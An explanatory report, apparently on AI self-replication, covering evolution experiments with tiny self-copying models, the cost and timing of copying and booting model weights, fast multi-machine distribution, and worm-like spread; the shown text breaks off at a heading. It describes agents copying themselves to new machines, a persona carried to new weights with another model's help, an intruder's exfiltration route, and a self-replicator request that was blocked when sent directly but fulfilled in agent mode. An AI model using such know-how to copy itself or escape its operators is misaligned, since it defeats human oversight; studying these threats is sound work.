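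Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this genome while working as Hintze's coding agent. Hintze then asked other models to write one. Five of nine flagship models produced a genome whose offspring could also reproduce, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the eighteen models that Hintze ran locally in 4-bit form did. The provider's content filter blocked the request when it was sent to Opus 5.5 directly through the API.

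### Selection for good copies and for fast ones

To test whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze started with one that copied itself poorly. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies, mainly because it trained them too slowly. Its training settings came from 48 comment lines, so a mutation in those lines could change the settings slightly without breaking the program.

Each of the 100 members of the population had the same computing budget, 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It spent part of this on its own training and the rest on offspring:

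number of offspring = (budget − cost of own training) ÷ cost per offspring, rounded down

Each offspring took one trillion operations. The first replicator used 15.6 trillion on its own training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box then drew 100 offspring at random from the whole population to form the next generation, which could include some that didn't work.

Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. The population came close to dying out early, with only 7 to 12 working members in each of generations 1 to 3. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings at once. The first mutation made the network wider, and the second made it learn faster. All 88 working members of the last generation inherited both mutations.

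An earlier run rewarded speed alone. The less compute a member's training used, the more often the box selected it as a parent, whether or not its offspring worked. By generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model had taken 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population died out in generation 18.

Hintze next followed single lines of descent to see what happened to the parts of a genome that were not under selection. One genome contained an abridged short story. Over 300 steps, the resources needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, while the story shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes and accumulated many misspellings. Another genome contained 100 facts. After 300 steps, 26 of them had mutated, and the model answered only 84 of the questions about them correctly.

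A third genome contained the instructions for a simple game, catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Selection acted on the game score, and the genome varied these instructions by design while copying the rest accurately. The score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one GPU. Other parts of the genome got worse. A mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed for many copies, but selection didn't remove it because resource use didn't affect the score. Hintze warns that it is feasible to select a tiny replicator for exploiting a security weakness instead of catching blocks.

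If a larger system ever evolved like this, it would probably lose its safety training unless refusing harmful requests helped it reproduce. It would probably also lose any dangerous ability that didn't help it spread. But these results come from single lineages of very small models, so we can infer little from them about how fast either loss would happen.

### Mutating the weights directly

Training a new model every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried a replicator that copies its weight file with small random changes. The model had 10,761 weights and wrote out a program that copied those weights and played the falling-blocks game. About one weight changed per copy at the highest mutation rate, and about one copy in 31 had a change at the lowest.

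Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. The working members improved in the game from 50% to an average of 57 to 60%, then got no better. More and more members stopped working, and at the highest rate most populations died out. Most of the mutations that changed the program affected the copying code, and selection couldn't remove the damage fast enough.

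Twelve populations at the highest rate survived in a different way. A mutation put a comment sign in the middle of the line that altered the weights, so the computer ignored the rest of that line. The program then made perfect copies, which spread because none of their offspring had a fatal mutation, but they could no longer improve. When Hintze then gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 populations in that test died out.

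Selection thus favored accuracy in both experiments, and here it led to perfect copying. Living things can't copy perfectly because doing so would take too many resources and because chance limits how far selection can lower their error rate, whereas a language model can simply copy the file. Hintze concludes that evolution by random errors may end itself in such systems.

### Teaching a real model's child

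The models in these experiments had learned almost nothing except their own genomes. For a more realistic test, Hintze fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an ordinary 0.6-billion-parameter language model, to write out a genome. The genome had the parent generate a large amount of text, then trained a child with the same design but random starting weights to match the parent's probabilities for each next token in that text.

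After about a billion tokens of training, most of the genomes the child wrote out worked, and many were exact copies. But it reproduced its parent's other abilities much less well. Hintze found that after two billion tokens, the child's margin above random guessing on seven standard tests was about a third of its parent's. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits equally well, so more training might help more than the curve suggests. Qwen had trained the original model on about 36 trillion tokens.

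Generating the text and training this child took about two days on a rented H200 GPU and cost $100 to $200, or three days on a high-end gaming card. The parent's weight file is about 1.2 GB at 16 bits, and copying it exactly takes ten seconds at 1 Gbps. An AI system that can reach its own weights therefore has little reason to teach a child rather than copy them. Hintze estimates that producing 100 better children, each trained on ten billion tokens, would take about four and a half years on one gaming card.

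Hintze measured only one generation in detail, though a genome written by one of the children was used to train a grandchild. The models that evolved also had only 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, while the smallest model that could write a working genome had 27 billion. Evolving a capable model this way isn't currently feasible, but cheaper chips or better training methods could change that.

### Changes that are not errors

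The best reply to the argument against evolution is that, although file copying is exact, variation can come from changes made after copying. A system can copy its weights perfectly and then fine-tune the copy, edit its prompt or add to its notes. If the next copy inherits these changes, the system has both inheritance and variation.

Selection acts against random mutations because most of the useful changes get lost among harmful ones. A system that edits a copy can instead test it first and go back to the old version if the new one is worse. Exact copying even helps, because it keeps the good versions from decaying. Hintze's explanation for why evolution should stop therefore doesn't apply to such edits.

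People already do something like this when they build on one another's fine-tuned models. A mathematical biologist who writes on Substack as alexwasburne argues that tools have always evolved through their users, and expects small models adapted to narrow tasks to prevail because they are cheaper to run. Whether this counts as evolution depends on the definition. Hintze does not consider a bus timetable improved by an evolutionary algorithm to be alive, because it can't copy itself. A model can still become more harmful over time if people keep altering it, but not without them.

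An AI system that fine-tuned its own copies wouldn't need copying errors to evolve. Hintze names this as the main possibility left open and did not test it. Each copy would inherit the weights and a set of training texts, vary the texts and fine-tune itself on them. Researchers have built parts of such a system, including models that write their own training data and populations of models that other software merges and mutates. Hintze knows of no system in which the training texts are inherited, varied and selected. He suggests calling such a system Lamarckian, after the biologist Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

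Prompts and notes are much easier to change than weights, and an OpenClaw agent can rewrite its own in seconds. Some prompts have already spread with human help. In 2025, GPT-4o users shared prompts for "awakened" personas, which claimed to be more than a simulation and encouraged people to share them. OpenAI stopped the spread by training its models against such personas, sending suspicious conversations to another model and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat interface.

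Researchers later tested whether one of these personas could move to new weights through fine-tuning. They first trained a GPT-4o model to favor the persona. Playing that character, the model discussed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 what a successor should keep, and the two produced 50 training conversations for a fresh copy of GPT-4o. The researchers then asked each model, without the persona's prompt, to rate seven possible identities from −2 to +2. Ordinary GPT-4o rated the persona 1.08 points below the average of the other six, the first trained model rated it 0.88 above, and the successor rated it 1.38 above. Training a version of Llama on the same conversations raised this difference only slightly, from +0.25 to +0.42.

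In a second test, the first model had to pick out its own answers from pairs. When it and its successor both used the persona's prompt, it was right 58% of the time in 50 tries, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence of a faithful copy, because the prompt alone was enough to cause such mistakes. The model mistook the answers of an ordinary GPT-4o with the same prompt for its own 78% of the time. When the successor ran without the prompt, the model told their answers apart in 49 of 50 tries.

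The experiment covered one generation, humans ran the training, and versions did not compete. It shows that a persona can pass to new weights in a changed form, but not that selection would improve it. Selection could do so only if many versions competed over several generations and the more successful ones left more copies. The 2025 prompts may have come closer to this, since a persona that persuaded more users to share it would have spread further.

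## How long it takes to make one working copy

Copying a model's weights can take seconds or days, depending mainly on the slowest connection along the way. A hop ends only when the copy works, so its duration covers six stages:

1. The source machine reads the weights from its disk.
2. It sends them over the network.
3. The new machine writes them to its own disk.
4. A person or an agent installs the drivers and serving software.
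5. The serving software loads the weights into the GPUs' memory and prepares to run them.
6. The model gives its first correct answer.

The last stage is normally the shortest. Once a model was ready, it took between 0.08 and 0.81 seconds to start answering in tests by Yuan, He and colleagues (*InstantInfer*, 2026). This stage takes much longer if the first answer is nonsense and someone has to find the cause.

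### When stages overlap

Copying a model to another machine involves reading it from disk, sending it over the network and writing it to the other disk. Copying programs normally send the first part of a file while they read the next, so the whole copy takes little longer than the slowest stage. Suppose someone copies 119 GB, about the size of a model with 120 billion parameters at 8 bits, over a 10 Gbps link between disks that read and write 2 GB per second. Reading takes 60 seconds, sending 95 and writing 60. The copy takes little more than 95 seconds if the stages overlap, compared with 215 if each waits for the one before to finish. With overlapping stages, a faster disk would make almost no difference, because sending is the slowest stage.

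Other stages overlap only in part. Yuan and colleagues give a formula for the programs that start up when a server loads a model, and it works just as well for a whole copy:

total time ≤ longest independent part + sum of the parts that must wait their turn

Installing the software mostly doesn't depend on the weights, so it can happen while they download. Loading the model normally can't start until both are finished. However, *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes a system called PISeL that divides a model into groups of layers and starts computing with the first groups while the rest are still downloading. This sped up startup on GPUs by 63% in one test.

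### Size divided by bandwidth

The time for the transfer itself is:

transfer time = size in bytes × 8 ÷ usable bandwidth in bits per second

| Size | 100 Mbps | 1 Gbps | 10 Gbps | 400 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kB (an agent's text files) | 4 ms | 0.4 ms | 0.04 ms | 0.001 ms |
| 119 GB | 2 h 39 min | 16 min | 95 s | 2.4 s |
| 1 TB | 22 h 13 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min 20 s | 20 s |

The times for 50 kB are unrealistically short. Before sending any data, the two machines exchange messages to open a connection and agree on encryption. TCP then starts slowly, sending about ten packets in the first round trip. If a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, 50 kB takes about half a second on any of these links.

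### Why long-distance transfers are slower

For large files, the usable bandwidth is often far below the advertised speed. One reason is that TCP lets a sender have only a limited amount of unconfirmed data on the way, called the *window*. When the window is full, the sender has to wait for a confirmation:

maximum speed = window ÷ round-trip time

With a 6 MB window and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, which is typical between continents, a connection can carry at most 60 MB per second, or 480 Mbps. A 1 TB copy would then take 4.6 hours, even on a 10 Gbps link. Using the full 10 Gbps would require a 125 MB window. Between machines in the same building, where a round trip takes less than a millisecond, the 6 MB window is enough.

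Packet loss also does more harm over long distances. Traditional TCP treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion, halves its speed and then speeds up a little with each round trip. Mathis and colleagues showed in 1997 that its average speed is roughly:

speed ≈ 1.22 × packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √loss rate)

If one packet in 10,000 is lost, a connection with 1,460-byte packets and a 100-millisecond round trip averages only 14 Mbps, and 1 TB takes six and a half days. With a 10-millisecond round trip, the connection is ten times as fast. Newer versions of TCP recover from losses faster, and a sender can also open many connections at once, each with its own window. Sixteen such connections with the 100-millisecond round trip carry about 228 Mbps if the link has room for them.

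Extra connections don't help when the link is full or the disk is slow. Ten equally active users of a 10 Gbps link get about 1 Gbps each. A hard disk that writes 200 MB per second needs 83 minutes to store 1 TB, although a 10 Gbps link could deliver it in 13 minutes.

### Connections in practice

Home connections are usually much slower at uploading than at downloading. Early in 2026, the US medians on fixed lines were 316 Mbps down and 68 Mbps up, according to data from the speed-test company Ookla reported by IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society. At those speeds, a 1 TB model takes seven hours to download and 33 hours to upload. Uploads are slower still on home internet that runs over the mobile network. IEEE ComSoc later reported a median upload speed of 18.1 Mbps for T-Mobile's service, at which 1 TB takes five days.

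Results also depend on how the test works. SpeedOf.Me, which measures a single connection in the browser, reports US medians of 143.5 Mbps for download and 38.5 Mbps for upload in the first half of 2026. ISPreview gives SpeedOf.Me's worldwide figures as 33.9 Mbps for download and 19.9 Mbps for upload. People who run speed tests may not be typical users, and a speed measured over a few seconds may not hold for a day.

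Rented servers are much faster. Amazon's cloud has long limited a single connection to 5 Gbps unless the two machines are placed close together. At that speed, 1 TB takes 27 minutes. Using several connections at once can be faster if both machines allow it. Four US supercomputing centers reported in 2021 that they could routinely move more than 1,000 TB a week between them over research networks. That averages about 13 Gbps, or ten minutes per terabyte.

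A download from a model hub can be no faster than the slowest of the hub, the receiving end and the downloading program. Hugging Face has said that its ordinary Python download tool reaches about 500 MB per second at most, and it offers faster software for better connections. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take 52 minutes to download at that speed and 11 hours at the US median speed for home downloads.

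### Sending fewer bytes

Hugging Face's Xet system uses *deduplication*, which means leaving out data that the receiver already has. In an example from the company's *Xet is on the Hub*, a user adds 1 MB to a 5 GB file. Uploading only the new data takes a tenth of a second at 50 Mbps, compared with 13 minutes for the whole file.

Hugging Face's *From Chunks to Blocks* describes a larger case, a collection of quantized versions of the model Gemma 2 9B. Removing repeated chunks (deduplication) cut the upload from 191 GB to 97 GB and the estimated time from 509 to 258 minutes. The post gives the speed as 50 MB per second, but the times match 50 megabits per second. At 50 MB per second, the upload would take about an hour without deduplication and half an hour with it.

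In another test, on a dataset with many versions, Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* reports that the average download took 19 minutes instead of 51, partly because of better compression and fewer network requests. These savings depend on what the receiver or the hub already holds, so they are very small for the first copy of a single model on an empty machine, or for a full fine-tune that has changed nearly every weight.

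*Lossless compression* helps even with a first copy. Unlike quantization, it restores every bit, so the unpacked file has the same hash as the original. It works on model weights because their exponents are very repetitive. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found that of the 256 possible exponents in bfloat16, only about 40 occur in the models it examined. *ZipServ* (2026) found that the seven most common ones account for over 95% of the weights. An ideal code would need only about 2.6 bits for each exponent, because it gives the common ones short codes. The sign and the fraction look nearly random and still take about 8 bits:

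smallest size ÷ original size ≈ (8 + 2.6) ÷ 16 = 0.66

Lossless compression can speed up a transfer by shrinking the weights. The method in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* reduces bfloat16 models to about 70% of their original size. *Huff-LLM* (2025) describes earlier work that saved 17 to 33% on 16-bit models, with the larger savings on bfloat16. Another method saved 33% but made the model run a third slower, because it unpacked the weights during use. Someone who only wants a faster transfer can avoid this slowdown by unpacking the file once on arrival.

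Compressing a 1 TB model to 70% of its size cuts the upload time from the median US home from 33 hours to 23. At 400 Gbps, compression saves only six seconds, and unpacking the model could easily take longer.

Lossless compression saves less on models already stored in fewer bits. *To Compress or Not* (2025) found that exponents carry only 2 to 3 bits of information across many kinds of models. A common 8-bit format has four exponent bits, so compressing them perfectly would save one or two bits per weight, or 12 to 25%. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports substantial redundancy even in low-bit formats, so a mostly 4-bit model like K3 might still shrink somewhat.

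### From a file on disk to a first answer

A *cold start* is the time from launching the serving software until the model is ready. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, measured cold starts of 57 to 85 seconds for small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on servers that had the software installed but had never run the models. Loading the weights took only 5 to 11% of that time.

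Qwen2.5-7B, for example, took 74.3 seconds, including 6.9 to load the weights. The software spent 24.4 seconds compiling the model into fast code for the GPU and 12.6 measuring how much memory was left for conversations. Starting the main process and the engine that runs the model took another 24.7.

Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, found a similar share for loading, 7 to 10%. They also showed that an expensive GPU doesn't help much because startup depends mostly on the CPU. At least one CPU core was fully busy throughout startup, but rarely more than two, and replacing an H100 with a cheaper L40S GPU made almost no difference to most steps. Their 3-billion-parameter model was ready in 20 seconds, much faster than Kim and colleagues' smallest, partly because the machine had kept the compiled code from an earlier run and already held the weights in memory, advantages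 a newly copied model would not have.

The compiled code can be copied along with the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, Kim and colleagues found that reusing 34 MB of it from another server saved 27.2 seconds. Sending 34 MB takes about 0.3 seconds at 1 Gbps. With this and other shortcuts, they reduced cold starts to 11 to 21 seconds. Their test used two similar servers, and compiled code may not work on a machine with a different GPU or software version.

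Larger models take longer, and loading accounts for a larger share of the time. Yuan and colleagues measured about 50 seconds for models below 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those around 70 billion and 300 seconds for those above 400 billion. File size matters more than the number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B loads more slowly than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, because Llama's weights take 16 bits each and DeepSeek's take only 8. vLLM spent 58 of 107 seconds setting up the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B and loading its weights. That is about 1 GB per second, though the storage in the researchers' faster cluster can deliver 50 GB per second.

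Loading takes longer than the hardware requires mainly because the software loads the model's many tables of weights one by one. Yuan and colleagues instead read the file in large chunks and copied each chunk to the GPU while reading the next. This made loading up to 32 times faster, but the whole cold start at most 7.2 times faster, because the other steps still took time. The gap is even wider on the newest machines. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that loading DeepSeek V4 Pro took 45 to 117 seconds, although the link to each GPU could have carried its share in 1.2 seconds. Engineers are closing this gap quickly, and NVIDIA reports in *ModelExpress* that it cut the same model's startup from eight minutes to under two.

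### The bottleneck depends on the setting

The table below applies these figures to a 119 GB model. The loading time is for models of around 70 billion parameters, whose files are a similar size at 16 bits.

| Setting | Sending the weights | Getting the software | Loading and starting | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to a rented server, 68 Mbps | 3.9 hours | 15 seconds to download, plus setup | About 3 minutes | Upload speed |
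| One cloud server to an unfamiliar one, 5 Gbps | 3 minutes | 15 seconds to download, plus setup | About 3 minutes | Often setup |
| Within a data center, 400 Gbps | 2.4 seconds | Already installed | About 3 minutes | Loading |

Setup is the hardest part to predict, because nobody knows in advance how long a driver problem or a software bug will take to fix. Air and colleagues' agents, which also had to gain access to each new machine, needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy. A second copy on an identical machine should go faster, because the person or agent can reuse the settings that worked.

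To run the model at a useful speed, the new machine also needs a suitable accelerator, a GPU or similar chip with enough memory for the weights. Suppose a 119 GB model uses all its weights for every token, and the machine reads them from a disk at 7 GB per second. Each token takes about 17 seconds, and a 500-token answer takes about 2.4 hours. Two H100 GPUs can hold the whole model in memory and read through it in about 0.02 seconds. A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token, so it slows down less, but a model as large as K3 would still be very slow without GPUs.

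A faster connection would deliver the file sooner, but the model wouldn't answer any faster. Moving the file to a better machine would speed up the answers but require another transfer.

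## Copying a model to many machines at once

Companies that run large models often need many new copies at once. Zhu and colleagues list the main reasons: starting a service on a group of GPUs, adding servers when demand rises, reloading a model that the company had unloaded to free hardware, and replacing machines that fail. Releasing a new version also means replacing the weights on every server.

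Reinforcement learning creates copies far more often. A model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. One group of GPUs normally generates the attempts while another does the training, so the first group needs new weights after every step. In one run reported in RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), the median step took 263 seconds, or about 330 updates a day. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of their time waiting for new weights.

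### Trees and chains

Suppose one machine has a model of size *S*, *n* other machines need it, and every machine can send and receive at speed *B*. If the first machine serves the others one after another, the last one has its copy after:

time = n × S ÷ B

Sending a model to several receivers at once takes just as long as sending it to them one after another, because they share the sender's link. Zhu and colleagues measured 825 GB per second from one GPU to a single receiver, but about 104 GB per second to each receiver when eight copied from it at once.

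It is much faster if the receivers help. After the first copy, two machines have the model and both can send it, then four, then eight. After *r* rounds, 2^r machines have it, including the original. The time for this doubling tree is therefore:

time = log₂(n + 1) × S ÷ B, rounding the logarithm up

In a tree, a machine waits for the whole model before passing it on. A chain avoids this wait. The sender cuts the model into *k* chunks, and each machine forwards a chunk to the next machine while receiving the following one. A chunk takes S ÷ (k × B) to send. The first receiver has the whole model after *k* of these periods, and every later receiver finishes one period after its neighbor, so the last one finishes after k + n − 1 periods:

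time = (S ÷ B) × (1 + (n − 1) ÷ k)

For a 1 TB model, links of 50 GB per second (400 Gbps), 1,000 receivers and 1,000 chunks, the results are:

| Method | Time for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|
| One after another | 5.6 hours |
| Doubling tree | 200 seconds |
| Chain | 40 seconds |

A single copy takes 20 seconds at this speed, so the chain makes a thousand copies in twice the time of one. With 10,000 chunks, the thousand copies would take 22 seconds. But very small chunks waste capacity. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of 400 Gbps connection. Single transfers of about 1 MB used 36% of the capacity on one and 61% on the other, while transfers of about 32 MB used 84% and 95%.

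The formulas assume that every machine can send and receive at full speed simultaneously, that the switches between them can carry all the traffic, and that each receiver can store data as fast as it arrives. The formulas also leave out setup time and failures. In a simple chain, one broken machine cuts off all the machines after it, and one slow link delays all the machines beyond that link.

Failures are common in large clusters. Ren, Qin and colleagues (*TENT*, 2026) counted 382 failures in a month at one financial technology company, which took an average of 160 minutes to repair. Their software cuts each transfer into small slices and sends each slice over the connection predicted to be fastest. When the researchers disabled one of a machine's eight network cards during a transfer, the speed dropped for less than 50 milliseconds.

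Measurements on real clusters show the same basic pattern. Jiang and colleagues timed transfers from one source machine to increasing numbers of receivers. The time rose almost in proportion to the number of receivers when the source sent the data to each one directly, but stayed roughly the same when receivers relayed the data to one another.

### Writing directly into another machine's memory

These systems are fast partly because they use *remote direct memory access* (RDMA). In an ordinary transfer, the receiving computer's operating system handles the incoming packets, and its processor copies the data to the program that needs them. With RDMA, the receiver sets aside a region of memory in advance and gives the sender its address and an access key. The sender's network card can then write there without involving the receiver's processor. Many systems can use RDMA to write directly into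 a GPU's memory.

Licker and colleagues at the AI search company Perplexity used RDMA to update Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Their software took about 1.3 seconds to send the weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 GPUs that generated text. Earlier systems needed 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size.

The transfer could finish in 1.3 seconds because it was split across many network links. Sending the whole 1 TB model over a single 400 Gbps link would have taken 20 seconds. The 128 receiving GPUs held four copies of the model, each spread over 32 GPUs, so each GPU needed only about 31 GB, which takes roughly 0.6 seconds to send. Many training GPUs also sent at once, each with its own 400 Gbps of network capacity. Before the first update, a control program worked out which GPU would send which weights to which receiver, and later updates reused this plan.

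### Converting costs more than sending

Most of the 1.3 seconds was spent preparing the weights and waiting for other GPUs. On one training GPU, measured during a 1.23-second update, reassembling weights that training had spread over several GPUs took 0.52 seconds, waiting for other GPUs took 0.36, and reducing the weights from 16 bits to 8 took 0.09. Sending the weights overlapped with this work and added at most 0.04 seconds.

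The weights need converting because training and text generation arrange them differently. A training program may divide a table of weights among several GPUs by rows, while the serving software needs it divided by columns, combined with another table or stored in fewer bits. As with loading from disk, handling a model's tens of thousands of tables one at a time adds to the delay.

In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) sent 260 GB of weights from one machine with eight B200 GPUs to three others like it, over links totaling 3,200 Gbps per machine. At the speed they measured, the transfer needed about 0.7 seconds for each receiving machine, or about two seconds for all three in turn. But updates took 15 to 18 seconds from the first send until the receivers could generate text again, and averaged 18.6 seconds during a live training run. Gathering, converting and loading the weights took up the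 rest of the time.

Yao and He had little reason to make the update faster, since it took only 1.4% of a training step, which lasted 22 minutes on average. Memory was a more serious problem in the first attempts. All six copies of the serving software ran out of it because the receivers had filled their GPU memory with other data, leaving only 3.3 GB for incoming chunks of 4.8 GB. Sending smaller chunks and leaving more memory free solved the problem.

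### How the systems compare

Miles, the training system from RadixArk, offers two ways to send weights over a fast network. In a broadcast, every receiving GPU gets all the weights, including those it doesn't need. In the direct method, many training GPUs send at once and each receiver gets only its own part. With 32 machines on each side, the direct method cut the time to update Kimi K2 from 53.3 seconds to 7.2. But on a single machine it was up to 70% slower than the broadcast, because it has to rearrange the weights first and has no extra links to speed up the transfer.

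WeightBridge, developed at Meta and Harvard, also removes duplicate sending. The training machines together send just one copy of the model, with different parts going to different receivers, and the receivers then exchange parts until each has what it needs. Jiang and colleagues give a lower limit for any such method:

shortest time = the larger of (model size ÷ total sending speed) and (data one receiver needs ÷ its receiving speed)

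If there are several kinds of receiver, the slowest kind determines the second figure. In one of their tests, two machines each needed a 61 GB model and could receive 400 GB per second, so the limit was 0.15 seconds. WeightBridge took 0.18 seconds and the Miles broadcast took 3.57 seconds, about 20 times as long. RadixArk's own figure for the broadcast is 2.67 seconds, measured with the same model and number of machines but slightly different timing rules. Using that figure, WeightBridge would be about 15 times as fast as the broadcast.

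For Kimi K2 on 64 machines, WeightBridge took 2.12 times the limit, or about 2.7 seconds if each of the four machines that share a copy needs a quarter of the weights. That is twice as long as Licker and colleagues' update, but Jiang and colleagues sent 16-bit weights, which take up twice as much space.

Zhu and colleagues copied a finished model from GPU to GPU, so it needed no conversion. Their system, FlashBoot, loaded up to eight new copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro in about 0.32 seconds by passing the weights along a chain, compared with 87 seconds for the existing method. All the GPUs were in one rack, connected by links far faster than an ordinary data-center network. At full link speed, making eight copies one after another would take only about two seconds, so the chain explains little of the improvement. Most of it came from avoiding a setup procedure that took 10 to 110 seconds before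 any weights moved, and from storing the weights in one continuous block.

| System | What it copied | Hardware | Time | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fabric-lib (Licker and colleagues) | Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | 256 GPUs to 128 | 1.3 s | Gathering, converting and sending |
| FlashNext-RL (Yao and He) | 260 GB | 1 machine to 3, with 8 B200 GPUs each | 15–18 s | First send until text generation resumes |
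| Miles, direct (*Miles v0.1*) | Kimi K2 | 32 H100 machines to 32 | 7.2 s | End of the pause in generation until the update call returns |
| WeightBridge (Jiang and colleagues) | 61 GB | 2 H100 machines to 2 | 0.18 s | First GPU stopping until the last resumes |
| TENT (Ren and colleagues) | Qwen3-235B, 235 billion parameters | 8 H800 GPUs | 10.3 s | Start of the update until every GPU has installed the weights |
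| FlashBoot (Zhu and colleagues) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Up to 8 new copies on 4 GPUs each, in one GB300 rack | 0.32 s | Filling GPU memory only |

Each system's developers supplied its times, and they used different models, hardware and starting points, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The table does show that a well-equipped operator can update very large models in seconds. Software also makes a big difference. Ren and colleagues report that updating trillion-parameter models on 256 older H20 GPUs took tens of seconds.

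### Sending only the changes

A training step changes only a small fraction of a model's bytes. Miles has a third method that copies only those bytes and doesn't need RDMA. Each receiving machine starts with the same base model, the trainer writes the changed bytes to shared storage, and the receivers use them to update their own files. Text generation stops only while the serving software loads the updated files.

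This saves a lot of data but adds a way for the update to fail. By default, the file of changes records which bits differ between the old and new versions, so applying it twice flips those bits back and restores the old weights. Miles therefore calculates checksums of the finished weights and stops the update if any checksum is wrong. A second format stores the new values themselves, so applying it twice is harmless, but the file is larger.

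Miles also has a test for weights that never arrived. It fills the receiver's memory with random numbers, runs an update and compares the result with the trainer's weights, normally requiring every bit to match. Any part the update missed still contains random numbers. Without the random fill, weights left from an earlier load could hide the omission.

Fast, exact copying spreads mistakes as quickly as improvements. If training makes a model harmful, every machine that generates text can have the harmful version a few seconds later, and the hashes will match because the copies are exact. The operator can restore an earlier version just as quickly if it notices the problem and has kept one.

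### BitTorrent and content-delivery networks

Receivers can help one another on the public internet too. BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, splits a file into pieces and publishes a hash of each one. Users download different pieces and trade them before they have the whole file. The software usually downloads the rarest pieces first, which helps keep pieces from disappearing when a few users leave. As with a Merkle tree, users can safely accept pieces from strangers because they can check each one against its hash.

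When the users have different upload and download speeds, the time depends on three limits:

shortest time = the largest of:
- file size ÷ first sender's upload speed
- file size ÷ slowest receiver's download speed
- n × file size ÷ everyone's combined upload speed

Sharing a 1 TB model among 1,000 homes with the US median speeds from the previous section (316 Mbps down and 68 Mbps up) takes at least 33 hours if the first sender has the same connection. Without help from the others, the first sender would need 3.7 years to upload 1,000 copies. Giving that sender a 10 Gbps connection reduces the 33 hours only to about 28, since the other users provide most of the upload capacity. These figures assume that everyone keeps uploading until the last person has finished, which real users often don't do.

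In *Dissecting BitTorrent* (2004), Izal and colleagues tracked BitTorrent downloads of Red Hat Linux 9, a 1.77 GB release, for five months. More than 50,000 users began downloading it in the first five days. The average speed was above 500 kilobits per second, and at 500 the file takes about eight hours to download. A single server with a 100 Mbps connection would have needed 82 days to send 50,000 full copies. Not everyone who started the download finished it, so the real time saving was smaller.

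A *content-delivery network* keeps copies of a file on the company's own servers in many places, rather than on users' computers, and directs each user to a nearby server. If 1,000 users download a file through 20 such servers, the original server has to send it only 20 times. If the file is a leaked model, the company can delete it from all 20 servers, whereas nobody can recall it from BitTorrent users' disks.

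Yao and He found a similar benefit inside their cluster. A central program had been sending the same 238 MB software package separately to each of hundreds of test environments. Putting one copy on each machine's disk reduced the setup time from 17.9 seconds to 4.7 seconds in a test with 20 environments.

### What an intruder would lack

The formulas apply to any network, but the times measured in data centers don't hold on slower ones. At 1 Gbps, sending a 1 TB model to 1,000 machines takes 93 days one after another, 22 hours with a doubling tree and 4.4 hours with a chain of machines passing along the model in 1,000 chunks. The chain is this fast only if every machine can store a terabyte, accept the data as it arrives and pass it on at full speed.

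In the data-center tests, the receivers were ready before timing began. They had suitable GPUs, free memory and software already running, and those using RDMA had already given the senders permission to write to them. An intruder would have to gain access to each outside machine and prepare it. Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes per machine to do this and copy the model, far longer than any transfer in the table above.

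Obtaining and setting up the software is much easier than buying or renting dozens of machines with 400 Gbps of network capacity per GPU. Several of these systems are free to download, and in a test by Jiang and colleagues, an agent running Claude Opus 5 connected WeightBridge to Miles in about 25 minutes of working time.

An intruder who took over an operator's distribution system would have its fast links, its permissions and machines already set up to receive the model, and could replace the model on every connected machine within seconds. But those copies would all be on hardware that the operator can switch off. To move one elsewhere, the intruder would still have to send it through the operator's connection to the outside world.

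## How fast self-copying software and AI systems spread

Self-copying software can spread faster than an intruder who has to prepare every machine personally, because each new copy can make more. Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine on their own, have spread this way for decades. AI systems have done so in experiments, on machines that researchers set up for them. A copy of a large model is hundreds of millions of times the size of the smallest worms, and takes minutes or days to make instead of seconds.

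### Doubling and saturation

Growth is *exponential* when the number of copies rises by the same percentage in every period:

copies = starting number × 2^(time ÷ doubling time)

Twenty doublings turn one copy into about a million. A worm that doubles every hour would therefore reach a million machines in 20 hours, and it would infect half of them in the last hour.

Real worms can't keep this up, because they can infect only machines that have a weakness they can use. As the worm spreads, more and more of its attempts hit machines that it has already infected. This slowdown is *saturation*, and a simple model of it is:

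new copies per hour = early growth rate × copies × (1 − copies ÷ vulnerable machines)

The early growth rate is 0.69 divided by the doubling time in hours. Once half of the vulnerable machines are infected, each copy produces new ones at half the early rate. Solving the equation gives the time that a single copy needs to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines:

time to 90% ≈ doubling time × (log₂(vulnerable machines) + 3.2)

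The length of an outbreak depends much more on its doubling time than on the number of vulnerable machines. A doubling time ten times as long makes the outbreak last ten times as long, whereas ten times as many machines add only 3.3 doublings.

### Three worms in the wild

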